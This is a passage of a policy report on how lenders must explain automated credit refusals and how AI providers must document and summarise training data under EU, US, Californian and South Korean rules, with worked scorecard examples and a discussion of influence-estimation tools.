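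Courts have had few chances to settle any of this. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) records questions about Article 86 from a Sofia court hearing a dispute between a telecoms company and a customer. According to Covington's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025), these include whether the customer can demand the algorithm and whether a judge can make the company hand over its source code. In *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026), the Court of Justice found a later set of questions between the same parties manifestly inadmissible because the Sofia court had supplied too little information.

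EU Law Radar reports that in another case, C-245/25, a national court asks whether an expert satisfies Article 86 by checking an AI-generated result against his own professional experience. In May, Smith (2026) wrote in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither C-806/24 nor C-245/25 could succeed on Article 86 yet. Until December 2027, therefore, the GDPR is the safer basis for a complaint about a credit refusal.

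### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to a statement of the specific principal reasons. A lender can send the reasons with the refusal or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. A statement that she failed to reach the required score is not enough.

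Regulation B's official interpretation lets a lender name a factor without describing how or why it counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Covington's *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023) quotes another rule from the same interpretation, which requires the lender to disclose the actual reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with her creditworthiness.

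The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, has issued circulars on how the duty to give reasons for a refusal applies to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) concerns the agency's sample forms, which include a checklist of common reasons. A lender can't tick the nearest item if it isn't the real reason. For example, if a model counted the kind of shop where a customer uses her card against her, "purchasing history" would be too vague. Covington objected that the circular goes beyond the official interpretation by requiring enough detail for consumers to understand unfamiliar factors. The CFPB has also stressed that listing the key factors behind a credit score, which a separate law requires, doesn't satisfy the duty to give reasons.

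The circulars' status in 2026 is unclear. The CFPB's *Rules & Policy* page states that the agency withdrew many rules and guidance documents in 2025. Yet National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* describes a "Circular 2026-03", dated 5 May 2026, which holds lenders fully responsible for giving accurate reasons when they use complex algorithms. The description closely resembles Circular 2022-03, so the trade paper may have confused the two.

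The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, and circulars only state how the agency reads them, so the answer matters less than it might seem. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026. None of them concerns reasons for refusal, but one removes the "effects test", under which an applicant could challenge a neutral-looking factor because it disadvantaged a protected group. She can still find out that the factor counted against her, but she has fewer ways to use that information.

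### California and South Korea

California's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or healthcare. A business must tell people before it uses the technology and usually let them opt out. If someone asks afterwards, the business must explain in plain language why it used the technology, how the technology processed their data to produce an output, and how the business used that output in its decision. The explanation may include the parameters behind the output, but the business can withhold trade secrets.

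These rules may do little for someone who is refused a loan, though. California's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, including most of what a bank collects from personal loan applicants. The rules will probably matter more to job applicants and tenants.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is unusual in mentioning training data. For "high-impact" uses, which include loan screening, Article 34 requires an AI business to prepare and carry out a plan for explaining, as far as technically possible, the final result and the main criteria behind it, and for giving an *overview* of the training data. Article 3 adds the general principle that affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles.

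An overview would describe the dataset as a whole, for instance "the bank's 40,000 personal loans from 2012 to 2022, excluding incomplete files", without identifying the records behind one applicant's result. A bank using a purchased model for its own decisions might not have to provide an overview, because the duty falls on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services with it, and the bank might count only as a user. South Korea's older Credit Information Act gives borrowers a more direct right. They can ask a lender for the result and main criteria of an automated assessment and an outline of the information it used.

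### One refusal explained in two ways

Suppose the bank's scorecard has three items, and an applicant needs at least 60 points to get a loan. She has missed some payments. The table shows her points and what she would have scored without the missed payments.

| Item | Her points | With no missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 25 | 25 |
| Time at address | 9 | 9 |
| Payment history | 20 | 35 |
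| Total | 54 | 69 |
| Decision at a cut-off of 60 | Refused | Accepted |

In a few lines, the bank could tell her that it used her income, her time at her address and her payment history, that she scored 54 and needed 60, and that she would have scored 69 if she had never missed a payment. She can then check the data and dispute any missed payment recorded by mistake.

A lender in the United States needs one more calculation to identify the principal reason for a refusal. The applicant's lowest score is the 9 for time at address, but that item may earn every applicant few points. Regulation B's official interpretation suggests comparing each score with the average among applicants whose totals were at or just above the cut-off. If those averages are 24 for income, 11 for time at address and 27 for payment history, she is 1 point above average on income, 2 below on address and 7 below on payment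 history, so payment history is the principal reason.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed using counterfactuals to explain decisions under the GDPR in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly because a company can give one without revealing how its model works. But most decisions have several counterfactuals, and the company chooses which to disclose. If the next income band earns 31 points, a pay rise would also have brought this applicant to exactly 60. She might find that more useful, since she can't undo the missed payments.

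Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan warn in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that a person may not be able to change one factor without changing others. If the applicant had to move to another city for the better-paid job, her income points would rise to 31, but her points for time at address might fall to 3, leaving her total unchanged at 54. The bank may also have replaced its scorecard by the time she applies again.

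Suppose the bank sends the applicant a list of the past borrowers who most influenced her score. If the scorecard comes from a logistic regression fitted to 40,000 loans, the bank can estimate their influence quite accurately. The first person on the list might be someone with a similar income and two missed payments who defaulted after seven months. Without that person's record, the applicant would have scored 54.02. Removing the top ten records might raise her score to 54.2, still below the 60 she needs.

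The bank gives a history like hers 20 points and a clean one 35 because of its experience with thousands of past borrowers. This list gives a few examples of that experience, but it doesn't include her own missed payments or the cut-off, so it doesn't explain the decision in her case. A list of the most similar borrowers would have the same gaps.

| Law | What the bank must explain | Points and counterfactual | List of influential borrowers |
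|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Very likely enough | Fails, because it leaves out her data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Enough once the bank adds what its staff did | Fails on both |
| ECOA and Regulation B | The specific principal reasons | More than enough | Fails, because other borrowers are not factors in her score |
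| California's rules, where they apply | The purpose, how the system processed her data, and how the business used the output | Enough once the bank adds the purpose and any human role | Fails |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The result, the main criteria and an overview of the training data | Covers the result and criteria | Fails, because ten records are not an overview |

An interpretable design helps more than attribution. With a scorecard or an additive model, the bank can read each item's contribution directly. If it used a language model such as Steerling-8B to assess written applications, the list of active concepts might include "Risk and Danger", which doesn't identify any of the applicant's data. Attributing the output to words in the prompt would be better, since it could highlight the sentence about missed payments. But the bank could also delete that sentence and run the model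 again, which works on an ordinary language model too. It should compare the probabilities of "accept" and "refuse" rather than just two sampled replies, which can differ by chance.

### What people make of examples

Examples that fail a legal test may still be useful to the people who receive them, and researchers have tested them on users. In *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"* (2018), Reuben Binns, Max Van Kleek and colleagues described automated decisions about loans, promotions and insurance to participants and explained them in four styles. One style described a similar person from the past and what had happened to them. Another showed which changes in the data would have altered the result. Participants who saw several styles rated decisions as less just when the explanation was a similar case, but those who saw only one style showed no clear difference, so the effect seems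 to depend on being able to compare styles.

Jonathan Dodge, Q. Vera Liao and colleagues got a similar result in *Explaining Models* (2019). They showed more than 160 people explanations of predictions about whether defendants would reoffend, and found that people considered some styles of explanation, including those that cite similar cases, inherently less fair. An explanation should make an unfair system look unfair, so this isn't necessarily a fault. They also found that different styles exposed different problems. Explanations of individual cases were better at revealing that the model treated two similar people differently.

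In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeya Vikranth Jeyakumar, Joseph Noor and colleagues asked people to compare several methods of explaining neural networks. Participants generally preferred to see similar training examples for images, sound recordings and heart traces, but for text they preferred a method that highlighted the important words. A loan application is more like text than like a photograph, because its parts have names and one can point to the part that mattered.

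The explanations people prefer also don't reliably help them understand a system. Jasper van der Waa and colleagues tested explanations of a system that recommended insulin doses in *Evaluating XAI* (2021). Rule-based explanations slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but example-based ones did not. Both made people more likely to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither helped them choose better doses. In an image recognition study by Eoin Kenny, Courtney Ford and colleagues (2021), participants who saw similar training examples judged the model's mistakes to be less serious. Such effects could discourage someone from contesting a mistaken refusal.

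Data Protection Report mentions research by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in which people who learned more about how a lending algorithm worked showed worse judgement on average. This finding fits the Court of Justice's view that a full algorithm would not be a good explanation.

Most of these experiments used examples that resembled the case. Influential examples may look unrelated to it, which would probably make them even harder to interpret. None of the studies asked participants to contest a real decision about themselves, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether examples help people do this, which is the question that matters most to the law.

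A general description of the training data may be more promising. In *Data-Centric Explanations* (2021), Ariful Islam Anik and Andrea Bunt gave people information about a system's training data as a whole, such as who collected it and whom it covered. They found that this information could affect how much people trusted a system and help them judge its fairness. Such a description is also much closer to the overview that South Korean law requires.

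### When the training records are wrong

Attribution is most useful to a refused applicant when the model learned from records it should never have used. In that case, the scorecard can apply its rules to her correctly and still treat her unfairly.

Suppose the bank once let borrowers pause their payments, and its software recorded some of these pauses as defaults. Borrowers who had already missed a payment were more likely to ask for a pause, so the model overestimated how much a missed payment raises the risk of default. With correct records, the applicant's payment history would have earned 27 points instead of 20, her total would have been 61, and the bank would have accepted her.

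The counterfactual in the bank's letter would be accurate but would reveal none of this. She would learn that she was refused the loan because of her missed payments, which is true of the scorecard the bank used, and would have no reason to suspect the scorecard itself. A list of influential borrowers might show an expert that many of them were recorded as defaulting in the same few months. The expert could check those records against the payment ledger, correct them, retrain the scorecard and recalculate her score. The list only has to lead the expert to the suspicious records, because retraining then shows whether correcting them changes her score. The known errors of influence estimates, especially for large groups of records, therefore matter much less here.

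Koh and Liang gave some evidence that this can work. They deliberately mislabelled 10% of the emails used to train a spam filter, then simulated a person who checked the training emails and corrected any wrong labels. Checking the emails with the highest estimated influence first improved the filter faster than checking those with the highest loss first, or checking at random. Somebody still has to check whether each influential record is wrong, because an accurate record of an unusual borrower can also be very influential.

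The applicant couldn't do this herself, since the records belong to other people, but the procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet* might offer a way. The bank would give the disputed records to the data protection authority or a court, which could appoint an expert, as the Vienna court did for CK. The GDPR also lets the authority demand all the information it needs from the bank. Whether an applicant's right to an explanation extends this far is untested, because the judgment concerns how a company used her own data. She would also need some reason to suspect the training records. An ordinary audit comparing every recorded default with the ledger might find the same error without attribution, and would be feasible for 40,000 loans.

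If the bank bought the data from a broker that had no right to sell it, the purchase contract is better evidence of that than an influence score. Regulators don't need to show that a particular record changed a particular output. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete face-recognition models developed from customers' photos without proper consent. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in December 2024 that unlawful training can also affect whether a company may lawfully use the finished model. An influence estimate could still help the applicant argue that the unlawful data led the bank to refuse her the loan, but she would need the bank's records of where the data came from to know that they were unlawful.

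## Documenting high-risk systems for deployers and regulators

Someone refused a loan can rarely find out where the lender's training data came from. Regulators will be able to find out more easily, because the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to document the data's origin. The provider is whoever develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is therefore both provider and deployer, while a bank that buys one relies on the vendor's documents.

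### From the training data to the instructions

Article 10, which Osborne Clarke reproduces in its amended form, requires the provider to manage "data collection processes and the origin of data", along with labelling, cleaning and any gaps. The provider must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps against them. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Article 10 doesn't require the provider to measure any single record's effect on the model, but attribution might help the provider find errors to remove.

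Under Article 11, the provider must write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date, so that authorities can check whether the system complies. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents, which include:

- "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices, and "the relevance of the different parameters"
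- datasheets on the training data, covering their provenance and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them
- test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
- accuracy overall and for specific groups, and foreseeable risks
- human oversight measures, including technical help for deployers in interpreting outputs

The phrase about parameters in Annex IV comes closest to requiring interpretability. The provider of a scorecard can list its points, but nobody could describe the relevance of each parameter in a language model with 8 billion of them, so its provider would presumably describe inputs or components instead. The annex allows for this, since its items apply only "as applicable to the relevant AI system".

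Article 12 adds a requirement for automatic logs of the system's operation. The draft European standard on logging, part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines "traceability" in this article as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". This account should let an authority or the provider verify that the right version was running and that the deployer kept to the intended purpose. The draft also gives a broader definition, which covers the system's history from specification to retirement. Neither definition mentions a link between an output and a training example.

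Under Article 13, deployers get instructions for use. A high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. They must include information about the training data only "when appropriate".

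Article 13 doesn't prescribe any explanation technique. The words "where applicable" suggest that a system with no built-in explanations can still comply if deployers can interpret its output in some other way. A loan officer who sees a score of 54 needs to know that the cut-off is 60, what the usual default rate is at 54, and which applicants the score is less reliable for. If the bank later owes someone an explanation under Article 86, she will need much of the same information.

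Together, these documents let an inspector trace a refusal in March to the version of the model that produced it, and that version to the 40,000 loans in its training data. No provision requires the bank to trace the score further, to the particular borrowers who influenced it.

### Why the rules start late

The European Union's high-risk rules were due to start for credit scoring on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys, the rules now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to Cooley.

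Recital 40 of the Omnibus attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. Standards matter here because the Act's requirements, such as "sufficiently transparent", are too general for an engineer to know what to build. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are to write detailed standards on subjects including data quality, logging and transparency. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Providers can comply in other ways, but they must then document how they did so.

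The first standard to reach this status was EN 18286, on quality management, which became applicable on 14 October 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that the standard supports Article 17. It therefore covers how a provider organises its work, but not the detailed requirements of Articles 10 to 13, which fall to other standards. The table shows the state of the standards most relevant to documentation, based on Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) and the standards bodies' catalogues.

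| Subject | Standard | State |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | With the Commission in July 2026, consultation expected in September |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Same as data quality |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Consultation until 20 August 2026, publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German consultation until 7 October 2026 |

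Part 2 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, which covers transparency, is the standard that could settle what Article 13 means in practice. So far, its public description lists only terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance.

The new timetable is tight too. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If the logging standard appears as planned at the end of May 2027 and takes as long, providers will have about three months to apply it before December. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a standard could skip its final vote if the consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) states that comments from the consultation would then go into the next version, so early users may have to work with known flaws.

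Outsiders have limited ways to follow this work. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a German catalogue entry for the oversight draft, lists a price of at least €105.20. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how these standards are developed.

### What other standards mean by explainability

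International standards are more developed, and they mostly define explainability by who needs to understand the system and why. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 technical specification, relates explainability to its audience and matches methods to the objectives of groups such as industry, policymakers and end users. Methods for measuring training-data influence could fit in such a catalogue, but the specification's published scope doesn't mention them.

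ISO/IEC 12792 covers transparency more broadly. According to DIN's *Information technology* page, it defines "information elements" and their relevance to the objectives of different stakeholders. Some elements concern datasets. A provider could use the list to decide what to tell a bank or an inspector, but the standard provides a vocabulary for disclosures and does not set a minimum quality for explanations.

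IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, makes transparency measurable by grading it from 0 to 5 separately for each audience, including users, the public and accident investigators. For users, the levels are roughly as follows:

1. Written information, with examples of how the system behaves
2. Interactive training material
3. A brief explanation, on request, of what the system just did
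4. An answer to what it would do in a given situation
5. Continuous explanations that adapt to the user

A scorecard makes level 4 easy to meet, since a loan officer can change one item and read off the new total. A list of ten past borrowers would probably not meet even level 3, because it leaves out the application itself.

The US standards agency NIST takes another approach in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). In its view, a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, its audience should be able to understand them, they should correctly reflect how the system reached the output, and the system should recognise cases outside the conditions it was designed for. The first principle is broad enough that a list of influential borrowers would count as evidence. Under the second, the list could be a good explanation for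 a data scientist but a poor one for an applicant. The third would require the list to be accurate, which is realistic for a logistic regression and much harder for a large language model.

None of the four principles mentions training data, and none of these standards makes an estimate of training-data influence a condition of explainability.

American bank supervisors treat explanation as part of checking that a model is sound. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, they told banks to examine a model's design, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. They also called for a rigorous assessment of data quality, and for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand its operation and limits. A bank could have used influence estimates to assess data quality, but the guidance didn't require them. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve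 and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7 with more flexible guidance that excludes generative AI and AI agents. The new guidance still covers a credit scorecard, but not a chatbot that summarises loan applications.

### What the loan model's file would contain

When a bank assembles all the documentation the EU requires for its scorecard, the scorecard's readable design helps with some of it, and training-data attribution helps with much less.

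| What the Act requires | From the scorecard itself | From attribution | What the bank must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| General logic and relevance of parameters | The items and their points | Nothing | Reasons for the design |
| Output that staff can interpret | Each item's contribution | Very little | What each score means for the risk of default |
| Origin and selection of data | Nothing | Nothing | Provenance records |
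| Search for errors and bias | Sometimes a suspicious pattern | Records worth checking | Checks against the original files |
| Accuracy, including by group | Nothing | Nothing | Tests on loans left out of training |
| Logs | Nothing | Nothing | Logging software |
| Human oversight | A score that staff can recalculate | Nothing | Staff with the authority to override it |

The accuracy row is the easiest to overlook because a scorecard with visible points can seem fully transparent. Suppose the bank tests the scorecard on past loans and finds that 100 of the 1,000 employees who repaid score below the cut-off, as do 50 of the 200 self-employed borrowers who repaid. The scorecard would have wrongly refused 10% of the reliable employees and 25% of the reliable self-employed borrowers, which nobody could tell from reading the points. Even this test is incomplete, since the bank never learns whether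 the people it refused would have repaid.

If the bank used Steerling-8B, the model's list of concepts might help staff interpret a particular answer, but the bank would still have to measure how often the answers were wrong and for whom.

A readable model can expose bad data, as the pneumonia model did, but only if someone notices an odd pattern. A scorecard that deducts a few too many points for missed payments will look reasonable.

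### Looking for bad training records

To search for wrong labels with an influence method, researchers usually calculate each record's influence on the model's prediction for that same record, which they call self-influence. Suppose a borrower repaid her loan but the bank's file records a default. The records of similar borrowers pull the model's prediction for her towards repayment, and only the faulty record pulls it towards default. Deleting the faulty record would change the prediction a lot, so that record should rank near the top of a list for staff to check.

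Koh and Liang used this measure in their spam-filter experiment. Nautival tested the idea again, along with a simpler alternative, the length of each record's gradient. The table gives each method's AUC for distinguishing mislabelled examples from correctly labelled ones.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Self-influence, without correcting for curvature | 0.795 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.795 |
| Self-influence, with TRAK's correction | 0.781 |
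| Loss | 0.705 |
| Random order | 0.486 |

The first two are equal because, without the Hessian, self-influence is the squared length of the gradient, so both methods put the records in the same order. As in Koh and Liang's experiment, self-influence did better than loss. But the bank could get the same result from a simpler calculation, and the more elaborate version did slightly worse. In a second test, on training examples containing a hidden trigger, similarity between the model's internal states worked better than any influence method.

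Other methods need no gradients. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller compared the labels in ten well-known datasets with the probabilities that models assigned to them, then asked people to check the labels that looked wrong. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the datasets. People confirmed only about half of the suspected errors, so a bank would still need staff to check each flagged record.

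Self-influence is also likely to miss errors that many records share. If the bank's software recorded 300 payment pauses as defaults, deleting any one of those records would change little, because the other 299 contain the same error. Staff would probably do better to start from refusals that look wrong and trace them back to the records that influenced them.

Influence estimates can also help trace bias to training data. The influence formula works for any quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters, so one can replace the loss on a single output with the difference between two groups' average scores. The result estimates how much each training record widens or narrows that gap. In *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (2022), Romila Pradhan, Jiongli Zhu and colleagues used influence estimates to search for subsets of the training data, described by simple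 rules, whose removal would reduce bias. A rule such as "unemployed women over 45" is much easier to investigate than a list of several hundred row numbers. The researchers tested the method on datasets that included German credit records.

Removing such a group may be the wrong remedy, because its records may be accurate and deleting them could make the data less representative, which Article 10 also forbids. The bank may also lack the data needed to measure the gap, such as applicants' ethnicity. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, lets providers and deployers use such sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

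### Joining data records to influence scores

An influence method returns row numbers, but an auditor also needs to know which file each row came from and how it was processed. Nautival's tool Traceprop is meant to supply this information by attaching a record of the source file, row and processing steps to the data before training begins. A query can then return, for example, rows 4821, 7203 and 9100 of credit_scores.csv and show that the developer filtered and rescaled them.

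Tracing outputs to training data should work best for the kinds of models banks already use, such as linear and logistic models trained on tabular data. Traceprop's linear datamodeling scores for these models ranged from 0.62 to 0.88, about the same as or better than its score for a small language model.

Nautival also added up the influence of individual rows to identify which source table mattered most for a prediction. A lender might combine application forms, credit bureau files and its own payment history, so an auditor could use this to decide where to look first. The tool's score for ranking the right table first was 0.567 on data from the lender Home Credit and 0.670 on 1.3 million loans from Lending Club. A simpler method, which uses only the gradient for the applicant and no training records, scored 0.524 and 0.619, so most of the performance didn't depend on training-data influence.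 On a fourth dataset, about bank marketing, the simpler method did slightly better.

Nautival reports that on three of the four datasets, Traceprop beat the best trivial baseline by more than 5 percentage points, the threshold set in advance. On Home Credit, it beat a simpler method by only 4.2 points, so the claim holds only if that method doesn't count as trivial.

A description of data categories may be enough for some purposes. *Smart Data Portfolios* (Yalta and Yalta, 2026) proposes that institutions justify their training data by category, with regulators deciding which categories are admissible and how much weight each may have. This is closer to the dataset descriptions in Annex IV than a ranking of borrowers would be, but it wouldn't identify a faulty record.

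Traceprop can also export a compliance report labelled for Article 26 of the AI Act. That article sets out deployers' duties, including keeping the logs that a high-risk system generates. The report's main fields cover source files, influence scores, and any rows whose effect the developer has tried to remove from the model. They don't include the time of a credit decision or the applicant's data or score, so the report couldn't replace those logs. It would be more useful as a supplement to the datasheets in Annex IV, or as evidence of a search for errors under Article 10. Those duties fall mainly on the provider. Only the provider can run the tool, because Traceprop has to record the gradients during training.

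## Publishing summaries of training data

The European Union and California require the makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. These models can be used for many tasks and include the language models behind chatbots. By contrast, a bank's documentation of its credit model goes to inspectors and business customers.

### What the European form asks

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". Free and open-source models are not exempt. The provider must use a form written by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and states that its aim is to help people with legitimate interests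 exercise their rights. The notice is mainly concerned with copyright holders, but it also mentions people whose personal data a developer collected, businesses that build on a model, and researchers.

The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. It doesn't have to cover documents that a chatbot looks up while answering, unless the model also learns from them.

In the first part of the form, the provider identifies itself and the model, and gives the languages in the data and the date of the newest material. For each kind of data, the provider describes the content and ticks one of three size ranges. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Steerling-8B's 1.35 trillion tokens would fall in the middle range, as would a training set a thousand times smaller. The ranges are divided at 1 million and 1 billion for images,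 and at 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video.

The second part asks for more or less detail depending on where the data came from.

| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, with a link, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for which kinds of data |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
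| Websites it crawled | The crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the dates, the types of site, and a list of the main domains |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with its AI or on data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data | The names of any general-purpose models on the market that generated it, and information about other models used |
| Anything else | A description, for example of books it scanned itself |

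A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind that the provider used. If all of Steerling-8B's training text had come from public datasets, Guide Labs would have to name each dataset with more than about 40 billion tokens.

In the third part, the provider must describe how it respected copyright opt-outs and how it removed illegal material. EU copyright law generally allows text and data mining of works that a developer can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out by reserving that right.

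The form requires the least detail about licensed data because, the European Commission reasons, rights holders already know about the contracts they are party to. To protect trade secrets, developers also don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources. Two developers could therefore give identical answers even if one took most of its text from a single licensed news archive and the other took almost none from it.

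### Whose website is on the list

The provider must list the top 10% of the domains it crawled itself, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If a crawler collected text from 2 million domains, a large developer would list 200,000 of them and a start-up would list 1,000. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the scope of this rule.

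Because the list ranks domains by size, it would probably include a newspaper's site but not the site of an illustrator with forty pages of drawings. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain.

The rule also covers only crawling by the provider or on its behalf. A developer that downloads a snapshot of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, reports it as a public dataset and doesn't have to list the domains it contains. The illustrator could look up her site in the archive's index, but she still wouldn't know whether the developer had filtered out her pages, because the form requires only a description of the general approach to selecting data.

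### Deadlines and enforcement

The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027, and may leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or disproportionately hard to recover. Providers that keep training a model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change. A company that modifies someone else's model enough to become its provider reports only the data it added.

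The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office checks whether a provider has filled in the form properly, but it doesn't investigate whether a particular work was in the data.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had contacted developers who had not published the training data summary form or had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores a request can receive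 a second one, and then a fine. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as preliminary to a possible formal investigation.

The Commission seems to have taken no further action on the summaries since then. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions in November, but those were about safety incidents.

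### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, has no official form. It requires a "high-level summary" on the developer's website that covers twelve items:

1. The sources or owners of the datasets
2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. The number of data points, which can be a range
4. The types of data points
5. Whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent
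6. Whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. Whether they include personal information
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
10. The period of collection, and whether it is continuing
11. When the developer first used the datasets
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data

California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act applies to generative AI systems released since 1 January 2022 that are available to the public in California, whether free or paid. Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) notes that companies that substantially modify or fine-tune someone else's model also count as developers. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity or the operation of aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal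 bodies.

Some items require more than the European form does, such as the purpose of the datasets and the date of first use. Others, such as the fifth, reveal very little to an author. Copyright protects a work from the moment someone creates it, so nearly every developer that trains on web text has to answer yes to that item.

### xAI's challenge

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before the law took effect. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* lists three constitutional claims: that the law compels speech, takes property without compensation, and is too vague. The property in question is trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In January, xAI asked for a preliminary injunction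 to suspend the law during the case. Its motion, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports, added that developers spend a lot of time and money finding good data.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction in early March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* explains that he found only that xAI had failed the demanding test for emergency relief, and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. AI Law Wiki therefore overstates the decision when it calls it the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law.

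xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, quotes its description of the ruling as "flawed from top to bottom". Bonta replied that the law makes companies give consumers facts that help them choose between products. He called this "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The label matters because American courts usually let governments require plain facts about a product more readily than other kinds of speech. The appeals court scheduled the argument for 18 November 2026. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a policy group's guide to the case, expected a decision before the end of the year.

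xAI's concern about secrecy isn't baseless, since a rival could save work by learning which archives a successful developer had bought. CAIDP objects that xAI got much of this material from other people and now claims it as its own secret. So far, developers have also been able to answer without revealing much. OpenAI's notice, as Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, describes it, lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. A competitor could have guessed all of that. But a developer can't be sure that such a short answer is enough, because the law doesn't define "high-level", and a court that required more detail would make the trade-secret claim stronger.

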